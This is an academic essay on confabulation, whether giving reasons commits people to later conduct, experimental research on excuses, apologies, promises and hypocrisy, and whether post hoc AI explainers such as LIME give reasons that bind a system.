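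Philosophers who favour mindshaping use confabulation in their arguments. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, start from an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. Shoppers said which of several identical pairs of tights they preferred. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but explained that they preferred its knit or sheerness. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost nobody thought it had.

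Strijbos and de Bruin imagine that one of these shoppers, Josephine, falsely says she chose her pair for its knit. But she now has the pattern in mind, and from then on she buys only tights with that knit and recommends them to her friends. A friend who relied on her explanation would be wrong about why she chose the first pair but could correctly predict which tights she would buy later.

In *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (2019), de Bruin and Strijbos say that Josephine's explanation of her first choice remains false. But she gains authority over later statements that she likes that knit, because she has since acted in line with what she said. She could also change what she says to fit her conduct. If she took the test again, she might say that she probably just picked the pair on the right.

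They contrast her with people who have Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that causes severe memory loss. These patients may invent reasons that conflict with their past and that they cannot live up to later. They usually don't keep a diary or ask others to correct them. On this view, such confabulation is faulty partly because the patients cannot close the gap between what they say and what they do, and often don't try.

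Most people need to do more than speak sincerely if they are to act on the reasons they give. *First-person Folk Psychology* (De Bruin, 2016) describes a smoker who repeatedly and honestly concludes that he should stop. His partner tells him that his reasoning is fine and that he should ask his friends not to give him cigarettes. Josephine's case is easier because buying the same tights every time takes no willpower.

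In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) also thinks that confabulation can be useful, but because offering an explanation, even a bad one, helps people keep a sense of themselves as competent and coherent, which helps them pursue their goals. She also distinguishes different ways of giving the same wrong answer about the stockings. Sylvia believes that the pair on the right is the brightest and chooses it for that reason, so she is wrong about the stockings but correctly reports why she chose them. Roberto chooses the pair because of its position and only afterwards decides that it is the brightest, so he is confabulating. Swati thinks the experimenter wants a good reason for choosing the pair and tries to supply one.

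Bortolotti argues that even Roberto knows what he chose, though not why. This defence holds for the stockings, but people who miss the switch in the photograph experiment are wrong about the choice itself. She also objects that requiring people's statements about themselves to predict what they do next is too demanding. De Bruin and Strijbos reply that the standard depends on what is at stake. Nobody minds if Roberto changes his taste in stockings, but a parent who claims to love her children equally has to show this in how she treats them.

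The mindshaping view faces a more troubling objection. Josephine at least formed her own liking for the knit. The Swedish participant opposed state control of schools, then defended it because software had changed her answer, so she is living up to a choice she never made. If she still supports state control a week later, the view seems to count this as a success. By the same standard, a dishonest interviewer could give people opinions by asking them to explain views they don't hold.

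Part of this conclusion need not follow from the view. A person may usually withdraw a commitment she was tricked into making, just as a promise obtained by fraud does not bind her once she discovers the fraud. When the researchers reveal the switch, the participant can say that she was misled and return to her first opinion. Someone who heard her argue for state control would then have no grounds for complaint. De Bruin and Strijbos expect people to revise their accounts when they see good evidence of what happened, such as a video of the switch. However, participants in one of the Lund experiments were surprised and sometimes doubted that there had been a switch.

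This reply only helps people who find out about the software. If nobody tells the participant, she will go on acting consistently and others will go on relying on her, so nothing will seem wrong. Acting on a reason she has given makes a person easier to predict and hold to account, but it doesn't show that the reason was ever hers.

### Whether complaints of inconsistency are rare

Peters also argues that people's stated reasons capture the real causes of their decisions fairly reliably, with exceptions such as weakness of will. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and shortly afterwards makes decisions that conflict with this. People who know about both will usually criticise her, rather than merely conclude that she sometimes cares about experience and sometimes doesn't. Peters points out that such criticism happens but is not pervasive. A person has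 to understand her own dispositions well to live up to her stated reasons, so if people were generally wrong about why they decide as they do, they would often fail to live up to what they say, and others would constantly criticise them.

The recruiter's colleagues probably would criticise her, and a purely predictive view has trouble explaining why. But Peters does not cite any count of complaints, and complaints might be rare for several other reasons.

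People seldom see enough of each other's decisions to notice a conflict. Applicant A knows why the recruiter rejected him but will probably never hear about applicant B. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, for example, a reader of any one judgment would have found nothing to complain about, because the influence of the defendant's character appeared only when the researchers compared judges who had been given different defendants.

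Many reasons are also too vague to constrain what people do later. A recruiter who says that someone "wasn't the right fit" can reject or hire almost anybody next time without contradicting herself. If her reason was more specific, she may be able to find a difference between that applicant and the next, as courts do when they distinguish a precedent. And people who notice a real inconsistency may keep quiet about it, particularly if they want a job from her.

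Even if people rarely contradict their stated reasons, that would not show that the reasons were accurate when given. Josephine is perfectly consistent, but she was wrong about why she chose the first pair. On Peters's own account of self-regulation, a person may give a false reason and then make it true of her later decisions. Her consistency is therefore evidence about why she made those later decisions, not about why she made the original one.

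Peters draws on de Bruin and Strijbos, who are more cautious. They too doubt that people could be systematically wrong about the causes of their decisions and still live up to what they say. But they point out that people judge explanations partly by whether they save face and preserve trust, which does not always require accuracy. They call it an open question how critically people examine each other's reasons in everyday life, and note that psychologists did not design the confabulation experiments to test whether people can make their conduct match what they have said.

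### How to test the reason itself

Almost all of these experiments test whether a person keeps the same attitude to the same thing. The claim about reasons also requires people to apply the reason they gave to other cases. If the Swedish participant defended state control of schools because all children deserve the same standard, she should also become more supportive of other policies that would give them the same standard. If the recruiter cited experience, she should give experience more weight when she considers new candidates.

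A version of the card trick could test this. Participants would act as recruiters and choose between two applicants, one with more experience and one with a better reference. The experimenters would then toss a coin to decide which applicant to present as the participant's choice, and ask her to explain it to a listener. Most people would presumably cite the applicant's main advantage, so chance would largely determine who argued for experience and who argued for references. Some participants would be defending their real choice and others a false one, but those shown the more experienced applicant and those shown the one with the better reference would start out with the same preferences on average.

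A week later, the participants would see the original pair again, along with new applicants who differed in the same way. One comparison group would confirm their supposed choice without explaining it. Another would read somebody else's explanation, in case merely thinking about experience makes it seem more important. Of the participants who had explained their choice, half would make the new decisions in front of the same listener and half in private.

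| What is happening | The original two applicants | New applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the choice persists | She prefers the one she was told she chose | No effect |
| The reason stays on her mind | Either result is possible | She favours the quality mentioned, but so do people who read somebody else's reason |
| She holds herself to her reason | She prefers the one she defended | She favours the quality she cited, even in private |
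| She wants to look consistent | She prefers the one she defended in front of the same listener | She favours the quality she cited, but mainly in front of the same listener |

The researchers would have to include everyone in the analysis, even people who noticed the switch, to avoid the problem with the political experiments. They would also need enough participants to detect a modest effect, since someone who cites experience once may give it only slightly more weight the next time.

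Even then, the recruiter's behaviour would not settle whether she had made a commitment. To find out, the researchers would have to show the listener her later decisions and ask whether he is merely less confident in his prediction of what she would do or thinks he has grounds to complain.

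## Experiments on people who hear reasons: trust, blame and repair

Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on people who receive excuses, apologies and promises. Most measure how much the hearer trusts the speaker afterwards. But there are two kinds of trust, and researchers who use a measure that mixes them cannot tell whether the hearer thinks he has grounds for complaint.

### Relying on Jones and trusting her

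The difference between predictive and normative expectations also applies to trust. If Jones always leaves the building at half past four, her colleague can wait by the door to catch her, but he has no grounds for complaint if she works late one evening, because he was only relying on her habit. When he puts off lobbying her because of what she said about reading the papers, he is trusting her to meet an expectation she has accepted. Walker's account of trust covers only the second case.

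In ordinary life the two kinds usually go together. Calhoun (2024), in *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*, distinguishes being able to meet normative expectations from being disposed to meet the minimal ones. She thinks people presume by default that those they meet are responsible in both ways. They hire babysitters and sit down on trains full of strangers without looking for evidence of this. Many normative expectations are therefore also predictive. An observer can tell which kind of trust people have in each other only when someone fails to meet an expectation.

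Experimenters tend to define trust broadly. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, define it as being willing to make oneself vulnerable because one expects another person to behave well. This covers both someone who hands money to a partner because the partner's habits are regular and someone who would feel betrayed if the partner kept it.

### Why people blame instead of changing their forecast

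McGeer argues that blame would be puzzling if folk psychology were only for explaining and predicting behavior, since people could just revise their view of anyone who misbehaved. In her view, people blame each other because nobody ever finishes learning to live by shared norms. The norms keep changing, and moral norms often require people to act against what they want most at that moment. Like the chess players she describes, people do better when others correct them.

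McGeer takes her account of blame from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who called responses such as resentment, indignation and gratitude reactive attitudes. People direct these attitudes at someone who can answer. Strawson contrasted them with an objective attitude, in which one treats a person as a thing to be managed. A person who meets with resentment usually feels bad and offers an excuse, a justification or an apology, which then changes the other person's attitude. In McGeer's main example, the wrongdoer shows remorse and apologises, and the person she wronged forgives her. By forgiving, he acknowledges that she understands the norm and has committed herself to it again. Calhoun adds that people value their status as responsible people and can feel insulted when others deny it to them.

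McGeer also uses this account to argue that blame is fair. On her view, a competent moral agent needs a disposition to learn from correction and a minimal, not perfect, ability to follow moral norms. People who respond to others' reactive attitudes show that they have this disposition. They are therefore competent, so they are responsible for what they do, and others may fairly blame them.

The weak step in the argument is that people who respond to blame do not always learn from it. An employee may apologise at once because his manager is angry, and learn only to hide his mistakes better. The argument works only if he responds to the complaint as well as the anger. Jules Holroyd, who comments on Calhoun's lectures, wants philosophers to pay more attention to the part these practices play in oppression. A demand for an apology may depend more on who has power over whom than on who did wrong.

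McGeer's claim that blame builds people's abilities is also empirical, but the experiments on hearers hardly test it. In nearly all of them, the wrongdoer is a fictional character or a partner following the researchers' script, so he cannot learn from being blamed. The experiments can show how hearers respond to a reason.

### Excuses for a late arrival

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled 54 independent samples from earlier research in a meta-analysis. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision or outcome was, and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more when the outcome had been bad for the hearer, and excuses helped more than justifications. That may be because the hearer has to agree that the act was right to accept a justification, but can accept an excuse without changing his view of how people should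 behave.

The content of an explanation matters as well as its type. *Explanations* reports that excuses and apologies satisfied customers more than justifications did after a firm had let them down, but only when the customers thought the explanation was a good one.

Mroz and Allen (2019), in *To Excuse or Not to Excuse*, tested a case close to Andrews's example of the latecomer. They showed 558 working adults a short video of colleagues waiting for a meeting to start. A woman arrived ten minutes late and gave an excuse, apologised or did not mention being late. Viewers imagined they were at the meeting, then rated how well she probably did her job and how willing they would be to help her, for example by going over their notes with her.

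| What the latecomer did | Expected work performance (1 to 5) | Willingness to help (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave an excuse | 2.84 | 3.75 |
| Apologised | 2.73 | 3.49 |
| Did not mention it | 2.61 | 3.40 |

The excuse did better than silence on both measures, though not by much. The apology did not differ significantly from silence on either.

Mroz and Allen explain this with the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people react to bad behaviour. The hearer looks for a cause, decides whether the person was responsible, feels anger or sympathy, and then wants to punish or help. An excuse affects the process early, because it suggests a cause the speaker could not control. Someone who apologises has already accepted responsibility, so she can only hope to soften the hearer's feelings. Mroz and Allen point out that a latecomer who keeps quiet breaks two norms, because people expect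 her both to arrive on time and to acknowledge being late.

Half of the viewers saw a woman who was always late, and half saw one who was rarely late. The woman who was always late scored 2.48 for expected performance and the other scored 2.99, a larger difference than any explanation made. If people stop believing someone who is always late, the excuse should have helped her less than it helped the woman who was rarely late. It raised her score by about 0.2 points and the other woman's by about 0.3, but the difference between those gains was not statistically significant.

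This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether an excuse becomes less effective when a colleague repeats it, but it is not a close test. Mroz and Allen varied how often the woman had been late, not how often she had used the excuse, and viewers saw her only once. People who had heard the same excuse about traffic every Monday might have reacted differently.

Viewers also expected slightly worse work from the latecomer when people in the video complained about her, whatever she said when she arrived. This fits the idea that a group decides together which reasons it will accept, although the complaints did not make viewers significantly less willing to help her.

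Mroz and Allen then asked 223 employees about a real person who had come late to their last meeting. The employees again expected better work from people who had given an excuse, with an average rating of 3.68 against 3.28. But their ratings depended much more on how well they knew the latecomer. About 71% of those who gave an excuse also apologised, so the separate categories used in the laboratory are uncommon in real meetings. The excuses were also not randomly assigned, so conscientious employees may have been more likely to explain themselves, and their colleagues may have thought well of them for other reasons.

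### Promises and apologies after a breach

Experiments can follow trust for longer by having the same two people deal with each other several times. Schweitzer and colleagues had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. In each round the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it on. If she passed it on, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was following a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned what he would have returned even when they kept their money, so all of them saw the same conduct.

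The groups differed only in the messages they received. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a note from the partner falsely saying that he would return $12. Before round 3, some received a promise that he would return $9 every time, including in the last round. Others received an apology, both, or no message. The table compares people who received only one kind of message with people who received none. It shows the estimated percentage-point difference in how many passed their money.

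| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise before round 3 | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Apology before round 3 | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |
| False promises before rounds 1 and 2, then nothing | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |

The new promise worked at once, but its effect shrank because the others were also learning from experience that the partner had become fair, and by round 6 it was no longer statistically significant. If the partner had already lied, the promise had almost no effect in round 3. The apology never had a significant effect.

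The earlier lies did more lasting damage. Deceived and undeceived participants saw the partner take the same amounts, yet those he had deceived were much slower to start passing money again. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that some of this distrust would never have gone away. They suggest that participants took the lie as a sign that he had meant to exploit them. That explanation is compatible with participants merely predicting what he would do next, since a man who plans to cheat is more dangerous than one who may have misjudged the game. Even so, the result shows that hearers compare what a person does with what he said, and that the same conduct makes them trust him less when it breaks his word.

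The participants' final ratings are better evidence about the two kinds of trust. After the last round, they rated the partner's honesty, integrity and reliability, and how much they trusted him, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among participants he had not deceived, his average rating was 4.77 if he had made the promise before round 3 and 3.48 if he had sent no message. The two groups had by then been passing money about equally often, so they apparently relied on him to much the same extent, but they thought better of him when his fair conduct also kept a promise. The partner who sent no message had no promise to keep, so he had fewer chances to show that he was honest. But the normative view predicts this, because someone who has accepted an expectation can earn credit for meeting it.

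The last round fits that view less well. The researchers announced in advance which round would be the last, and fewer people passed their money in it, presumably because the partner no longer had anything to gain by being fair. His promise had specifically covered the last round, but the promise alone did not detectably reduce this drop. Many participants seem to have trusted his word only while keeping it was in his interest.

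None of these messages gave a reason. The partner wrote that he had "really screwed up" and was sorry, but not why he had taken the money. Schweitzer and colleagues list the missing explanation as one possible reason the apology failed. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about promises but only indirect evidence about excuses. Participants also never met their partner, and an apology may matter more between people who know each other.

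Apologies may also restore less trust than people imagine. Scientific American's *Apologies Fail to Live Up to Our Expectations* describes another game in which a partner was stingy and then apologised. People who only imagined this predicted they would entrust him with an average of €5.20 out of €10 the next time, while those who really received the apology entrusted him with €3.31. Experiments that ask people to read a story or watch a video may therefore overstate the effect of apologies, and perhaps of excuses too.

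The best evidence on repeated apologies comes from *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which reports an experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers who had had a late ride. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip. In some cases an apology was worse than none, particularly when the company had to repeat it. One explanation is that the first apology leads customers to expect better service, so the next late ride breaks an expectation the company created. Customers may also find a second apology irritating, and few of them probably thought of Uber as they would an unreliable friend.

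The coupon probably helps partly because it is worth money and partly because it costs the company something. Szanton et al. (2025) cite earlier experiments in which people thought an apology more sincere if the person making it had to give something up. Giving a reason takes little effort at the time. If the reason commits the speaker, the burden comes later, when she has to plan for the traffic she complained about. Hearers who cannot see whether she does so can judge her by little except how sincere she sounds.

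### People who break their own rules

If a woman condemns people who download music illegally and then does it herself, others think worse of her than of a woman who does it but has never said anything about it. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that this is because her condemnation was a false signal, implying that she behaved better than the people she criticised.

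They tested this in five studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the first, in which 619 people read stories about misconduct such as cheating in a chemistry exam or missing a deadline on a team project. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, and thought her less likely to do the same thing, but only if they had no information about how she really behaved. In another study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than saying that she did not do it. But when she turned out to be guilty, readers judged her more harshly than a character who had directly lied about her conduct.

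These judgements are hard to explain if hearers only want to forecast what someone will do. The hypocrite and the liar both download music, and both have misled people about it, so a forecaster should discount what each of them says. Readers also thought worse of the hypocrite's character than of the liar's.

However, breaking one's own rule is not enough to earn this judgement. Jordan and colleagues also described "honest" hypocrites, who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes do it. Readers thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting an unrelated fault did not help. If stating a rule were enough to bind the speaker to it, readers should have judged honest hypocrites harshly too. The difference may be that honest hypocrites never invite anyone to rely on them. Schauer similarly explains the force of a court's reasons by pointing to the people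 who will plan around them.

The order of events matters too. *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy* (O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, 2020) reviews earlier experiments in which a person seemed more hypocritical if she stated a principle and then broke it than if she broke it first and stated it afterwards. In the second case, people supposed that she had changed for the better. We would expect this result if a statement commits the speaker from then on. It also fits the latecomer, whose excuse always follows her offence. Colleagues can accept the excuse as the start of better behaviour, but her next lapse will come after she has spoken. However, a hearer who only makes predictions might also give more weight to whatever happened last, so the effect of order is not evidence for one view over the other.

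O'Connor and colleagues think that false signals only partly explain why people object to hypocrites. In seven experiments with 3,468 people, they described a man who worked in an industry such as tobacco and secretly gave money to charity. He seemed more hypocritical if he gave to a campaign against smoking than if he gave to one against obesity. Because the donations were secret, he was not trying to impress anyone, but readers suspected that he was trying to clear his conscience without doing enough to deserve it. On this account, people object to hypocrites for taking moral credit they have not earned, including credit they give only to themselves.

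Schaefer and Jeffers use a game-theory model to propose that blaming hypocrites helps keep moral communication working, according to the University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025). Talk about right and wrong would be of little use if people could send false signals without penalty. Blame could protect reason-giving in the same way, because a latecomer's excuse is worth hearing only if she would lose something by making it up.

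### From a reason to a later lapse

Suppose a woman tells her colleagues that she is late because of roadworks that will finish on Friday. They accept this and expect her to be on time from Monday. On Monday they notice whether she is, and their trust in her rises or falls accordingly. Experimenters have tested parts of this sequence, but mostly with statements other than excuses.

| Link | Tested | Not tested |
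| --- | --- | --- |
| The reason changes what hearers think of the speaker | Yes, with excuses and justifications (Shaw and colleagues; Mroz and Allen) | Whether the change lasts |
| Hearers form an expectation about particular later conduct | Yes, when a speaker condemns an act (Jordan and colleagues) | Whether an excuse for a past act has the same effect |
| Hearers compare later conduct with what the speaker said | Yes, with promises (Schweitzer and colleagues) | Whether they compare it with a reason |
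| The comparison raises or lowers trust | Yes, with promises (Schweitzer and colleagues) | Whether hearers demand a new account or only lower their forecast |

The middle of the sequence matters most for the claim that reasons commit people, and it has the least direct evidence. Unlike a promise, an excuse at most implies what the speaker will do, so her colleagues have to work it out. They may instead accept the roadworks as her excuse on Thursday, forget about them over the weekend, and on Monday notice only that she is late again.

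### Whether wording counts for more than conduct

If hearers respond mostly to how good a statement sounds, people could build a reputation on the reasons they give without ever living up to them. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that this happens.

In their first study, 1,021 people read an interview with an invented politician from their own party. He said either that it is never okay for a politician to lie or that it sometimes is. Readers then learned that he had lied about where his campaign money came from. They thought the politician who had said "never" was more of a hypocrite than the one whose stated view allowed for lying. But they also thought the one who had said "never" was more moral and more likely to be honest in future, and they were more willing to vote for him.

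Huppert and colleagues found the same pattern in further studies, some of which used games with real money. People who said that lying is sometimes okay also did worse than people who said nothing about lying. The penalty did not seem to depend on whether the speaker later lied or told the truth. Even readers who thought lying was sometimes acceptable judged the speaker harshly for saying so. People seem to expect this penalty. In a pilot study, 10% of participants privately believed that lying is never okay, but 29% said they would take that position in public to gain trust.

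Research on denials also supports the objection. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people watched an interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. She did better to apologise if the accusation was of incompetence, and to deny it if the accusation was of dishonesty. *Denials and apologies* reports two newer experiments, with 465 people, in which denials also repaired trust better than apologies after a breach of integrity. A denial persuades hearers that the speaker was not responsible, so a guilty person has a reason to lie, at least until someone finds the evidence.

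But when Huppert and colleagues asked for ratings both before and after the lie, the speaker who had said "never" was rated lower once people knew about it. He stayed ahead because he had started higher. Readers took his words as a sign of how honest he would generally be, and that belief affected their moral judgement more than four times as strongly as seeing him as a hypocrite did. They may have predicted his conduct badly, and they had only one lie to go on.

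People who see more of someone's conduct give it more weight. In Schweitzer and colleagues' game, a few fair rounds did as much as a promise to get people passing money again, and participants remembered a false promise long after the partner had started to behave well. Viewers of the meeting video cared more about whether the woman was always late than about what she said when she came in. Wording therefore seems to matter most when hearers see little of what the speaker does. A voter who has watched one interview is in that position, as is a rejected applicant who will never hear about the recruiter's next decision. Jones's colleague works along the corridor and can see for himself whether she reads the papers, so her wording probably influences him less.

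## The argument that AI explanations do not commit the system

Suppose the recruiter's firm starts using software to sort job applications, as many firms do, and applicant A hears that the system rejected him for lack of experience. If the recruiter had given him that reason herself, her colleagues could have objected when she then hired applicant B, who had no experience either. It is less clear whether anyone can hold a program to its reasons in this way. Philosophers came to this problem through an older dispute about whether people should demand better explanations from machines than they accept from each other.

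### The equal opacity argument

The dispute is mostly about deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a huge number of numerical weights. Engineers can read every weight, but the weights interact in so many ways that nobody can follow how a particular CV led to a rejection. Such systems are often called opaque, or black boxes. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee concluded that an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life is unacceptable unless it can fully explain its decisions.

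In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object that nobody holds people to this standard. A loan officer may unknowingly favour well-dressed applicants. If asked to explain a decision, she will briefly describe the considerations she thinks mattered, and this is normally enough for the applicant to accept the decision or appeal. She can't describe the processes in her brain that produced it. The committee's standard could therefore keep accurate systems out of medicine and the courts, even though doctors and judges couldn't meet it either.

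In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out this argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh reject the second premise and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. Peters rejects the first premise and calls the reasoning based on it the equal opacity argument.

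The philosopher Cameron Buckner supports that premise with the choice blindness experiments, in which people sincerely explained choices they had not made. As Peters reports his view, people have to infer their own reasons, much as an outside program has to infer a network's, so a fair assessment would rate both as similarly transparent. Peters objects to this kind of reasoning because the experiments show that people are often wrong about their reasons, but the premise holds only if human decisions are never more transparent than a machine's.

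In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) says that a good enough explanation should be brief, preferably in the everyday language of beliefs and desires, and should let people predict what the system will do with other cases. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents learn more from being told that it wants to protect the local parks than from seeing brain scans of its members. A short explanation can also help people predict what a complicated system will do. One American tool for assessing offenders used 137 variables, but researchers found that they could predict its scores from as few as two facts, the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

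Zerilli asks only that explanations of a machine predict its behavior at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. He sees no basis for thinking they would do worse, because current systems have no hidden motives and are simpler than brains. Like the standard view of folk psychology, his argument treats a reason as a report that helps others predict what the speaker will do. It leaves out the possibility that giving the reason changes what the speaker does next.

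### How LIME explains a decision

A post hoc explainer is a separate program that approximates an AI model's decision after the fact and lists the factors that seem to matter. The best-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016.

To explain why the black box rejected A, LIME makes many altered copies of his application, for instance with some experience added or the reference removed. It runs each copy through the black box and records the score. It then fits a simple formula to those scores:

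g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z stands for one feature, and is 1 if the copy has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the amount that the feature adds to the score or takes away from it. LIME chooses the weights that make the following sum as small as possible, while keeping most of them at zero so that the result stays readable:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the black box's score for the copy, and g(z) is the simple formula's score. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that are more like the original, so the formula fits best near A's own application. If experience adds 0.4 to the score and a punctual application adds only 0.05, "no experience" comes first in the list.

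Such lists can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a network that distinguished wolves from huskies, and found that it relied on snow in the background of the photographs. Zerilli thinks this explanation gives people all they need, because anyone who knows what a wolf is can see that snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf.

However, the black box does not contain the simple formula, which may fit poorly for applicants unlike A. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Peters quotes, points out that an explanation which matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. She prefers models simple enough to need no explainer. LIME also leaves the black box unchanged, so the reason it lists for rejecting A has no effect on the network's decision about B.

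### Peters's reply

Peters accepts that people often misreport their reasons, but thinks they differ from AI systems in how they act afterwards. A recruiter who says she rejected A for lack of experience tends to give experience more weight from then on. Her statement may have been wrong about why she rejected A, but it becomes a better guide to her later decisions. A post hoc explainer has no such effect on the system it describes.

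According to Peters, engineers have good reason not to build this feedback in. Firms choose complex models because they expect them to be more accurate. If a simple explanation determined the model's later decisions, the firm would lose that accuracy and might as well use the explanation as its decision rule. Peters grants his opponents' assumption that accuracy requires complexity only for the sake of argument, and Rudin disputes it.

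His main example is a black-box model that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend after release (recidivism). Age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated in the records. The model relies on ethnicity, but the explainer lists age because age predicts the model's ratings nearly as well. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 prisoners from two ethnic groups, X and Y.

| Prisoners | Number | Rating one would expect from "age" | Rating the model gives |
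| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, group X | 40 | High risk | High risk |
| Older, group Y | 40 | Low risk | Low risk |
| Young, group Y | 10 | High risk | Low risk |
| Older, group X | 10 | Low risk | High risk |

Someone who relies on the explanation will predict 80 of the 100 ratings correctly. The errors will recur for the same kinds of prisoner until a programmer notices them. The ten older men from group X have the strongest complaint, because the model rates them as dangerous on account of their ethnicity and nothing in the explanation indicates this.

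Now suppose a parole officer makes the same decisions and sincerely gives the same false reason. If she then tries to act on that reason, she will start to rate the older men from group X as low risk, and her explanation will become true of her later decisions. Peters doesn't claim that this always happens, but he thinks it is most likely where other people check decisions, as in medicine and the courts.

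The example is less favourable to people than it looks, because a false reason gets corrected only if somebody notices that it is false. In 80 of the 100 cases, age and ethnicity lead to the same rating, so neither the officer nor her colleagues will see any conflict between what she says and what she does. If she doesn't know that ethnicity influences her, her belief that she goes by age may keep her from finding out. Readers of the judgments in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment could not have seen the influence of the defendant's character either.

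The example may also underrate explainers. The error arises because the explainer learned from records in which age and ethnicity are correlated. LIME varies features independently, so if ethnicity is among the features it can vary, it should usually detect that changing the ethnicity changes the rating and changing the age does not.

Zerilli discusses the reverse case, in which the model uses age and criminal history but the explainer cites race. He concedes that the explanation is somewhat misleading but still finds it valuable if it predicts the ratings, because it reveals a real correlation between race and the factors the model uses. The two mistakes are much alike for prediction, but they differ for a prisoner who wants to appeal. An explanation that cites race would give him grounds to complain of discrimination, while one that cites age might not, so an explanation can predict the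 ratings well and still lead him to make the wrong complaint.

Peters compares one person with one system and sets aside cases in which people and programs work together, which limits the argument considerably. Recruiters keep to their reasons partly because colleagues complain when they don't. Similarly, a network's engineers can compare its decisions with its published explanations and retrain it. If the comparison includes the recruiter's colleagues, it should arguably include the network's engineers. Peters could answer that the recruiter understands the complaint and changes her own conduct, whereas the engineers have to change the network from outside. That difference is real, but an applicant may care more about whether anyone makes the correction than about who makes it.

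Peters also argues that an experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis but unable to explain it because she has forgotten the reasons she learned as a student. Her intuition is opaque, but it rests on rules that other people once examined and taught her, whereas a network has usually found its own correlations in the data. Peters admits that doctors absorb prejudices in the same way as good rules, so people have this advantage only where their training was sound.

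In 2022, Peters knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. His evidence about humans came mainly from research on choice blindness, which suggests that people's tendency to act in line with the reasons they give is real but moderate.

Peters's practical worry applies whichever kind of explanation predicts better. Designers often recommend that AI systems explain themselves as people do, because users understand and trust such explanations more. If part of that trust comes from assuming that whoever gives a reason will try to keep to it, the design encourages unwarranted trust. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise expect people to judge a system by normative standards once it appears to act for a reason. Peters wants firms to tell people that the feedback is missing,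 though he recognises that this could also put them off very accurate systems. He also argues, in *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024), that scientists can reasonably trust AI-based research without full transparency.

### Whether a machine has reasons at all

Peters allows that explainers give reasons of some kind. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, thinks they give none under either of the two main philosophical accounts of reason explanations.

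On causal accounts such as Davidson's, the agent's reason is one of the causes of the act, and the agent takes it to favour the act. Graff finds it unclear what in a black box could amount to taking something to favour a decision. On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation shows why the decision looked good from the agent's point of view, so whoever offers it should be able to answer further questions about why the decision looked good. LIME can put "no experience" at the top of its list, but A can't learn from that list why the system rates beginners lower. Graff recommends treating these outputs as causal explanations, and warns that calling them reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the system too heavily.

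Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the word more loosely. They count as a system's motivating reason any information that plays the right role in producing its output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. They think people need such reasons in cases like that of Herbert, a manager who uses an AI system to help make hiring decisions. Herbert puts April, a Black applicant, among the best three candidates, but the system leaves her out. An independent body has certified the system as reliable, but Herbert knows that such systems can still be biased, so he can't tell whether it detected something he missed or is discriminating against her.

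If Herbert follows the system, he may be discriminating against April without being able to know it. Baum and colleagues argue that he is then not morally responsible for discriminating. The system isn't responsible either, and perhaps nobody is. If he can see the system's reasons, he can check whether the facts are right and sensibly weighted. One reason might be, for example, that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs.

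Herbert would need a fairly detailed explanation. In another version of the case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system no longer counts the degree in April's favour and treats the bribe as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he couldn't tell which of these judgements to dispute. He needs to know which facts counted for her, which counted against her and how strongly, which is roughly what a precedent supplies in Horty's model.

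Baum and colleagues regard LIME as only a starting point for explanations like this. Their proposal also requires the reasons to be the ones the system relied on, and simple approximations don't guarantee that. But the proposal does not require the system to commit itself to anything. Herbert makes the decision and has to answer for it.

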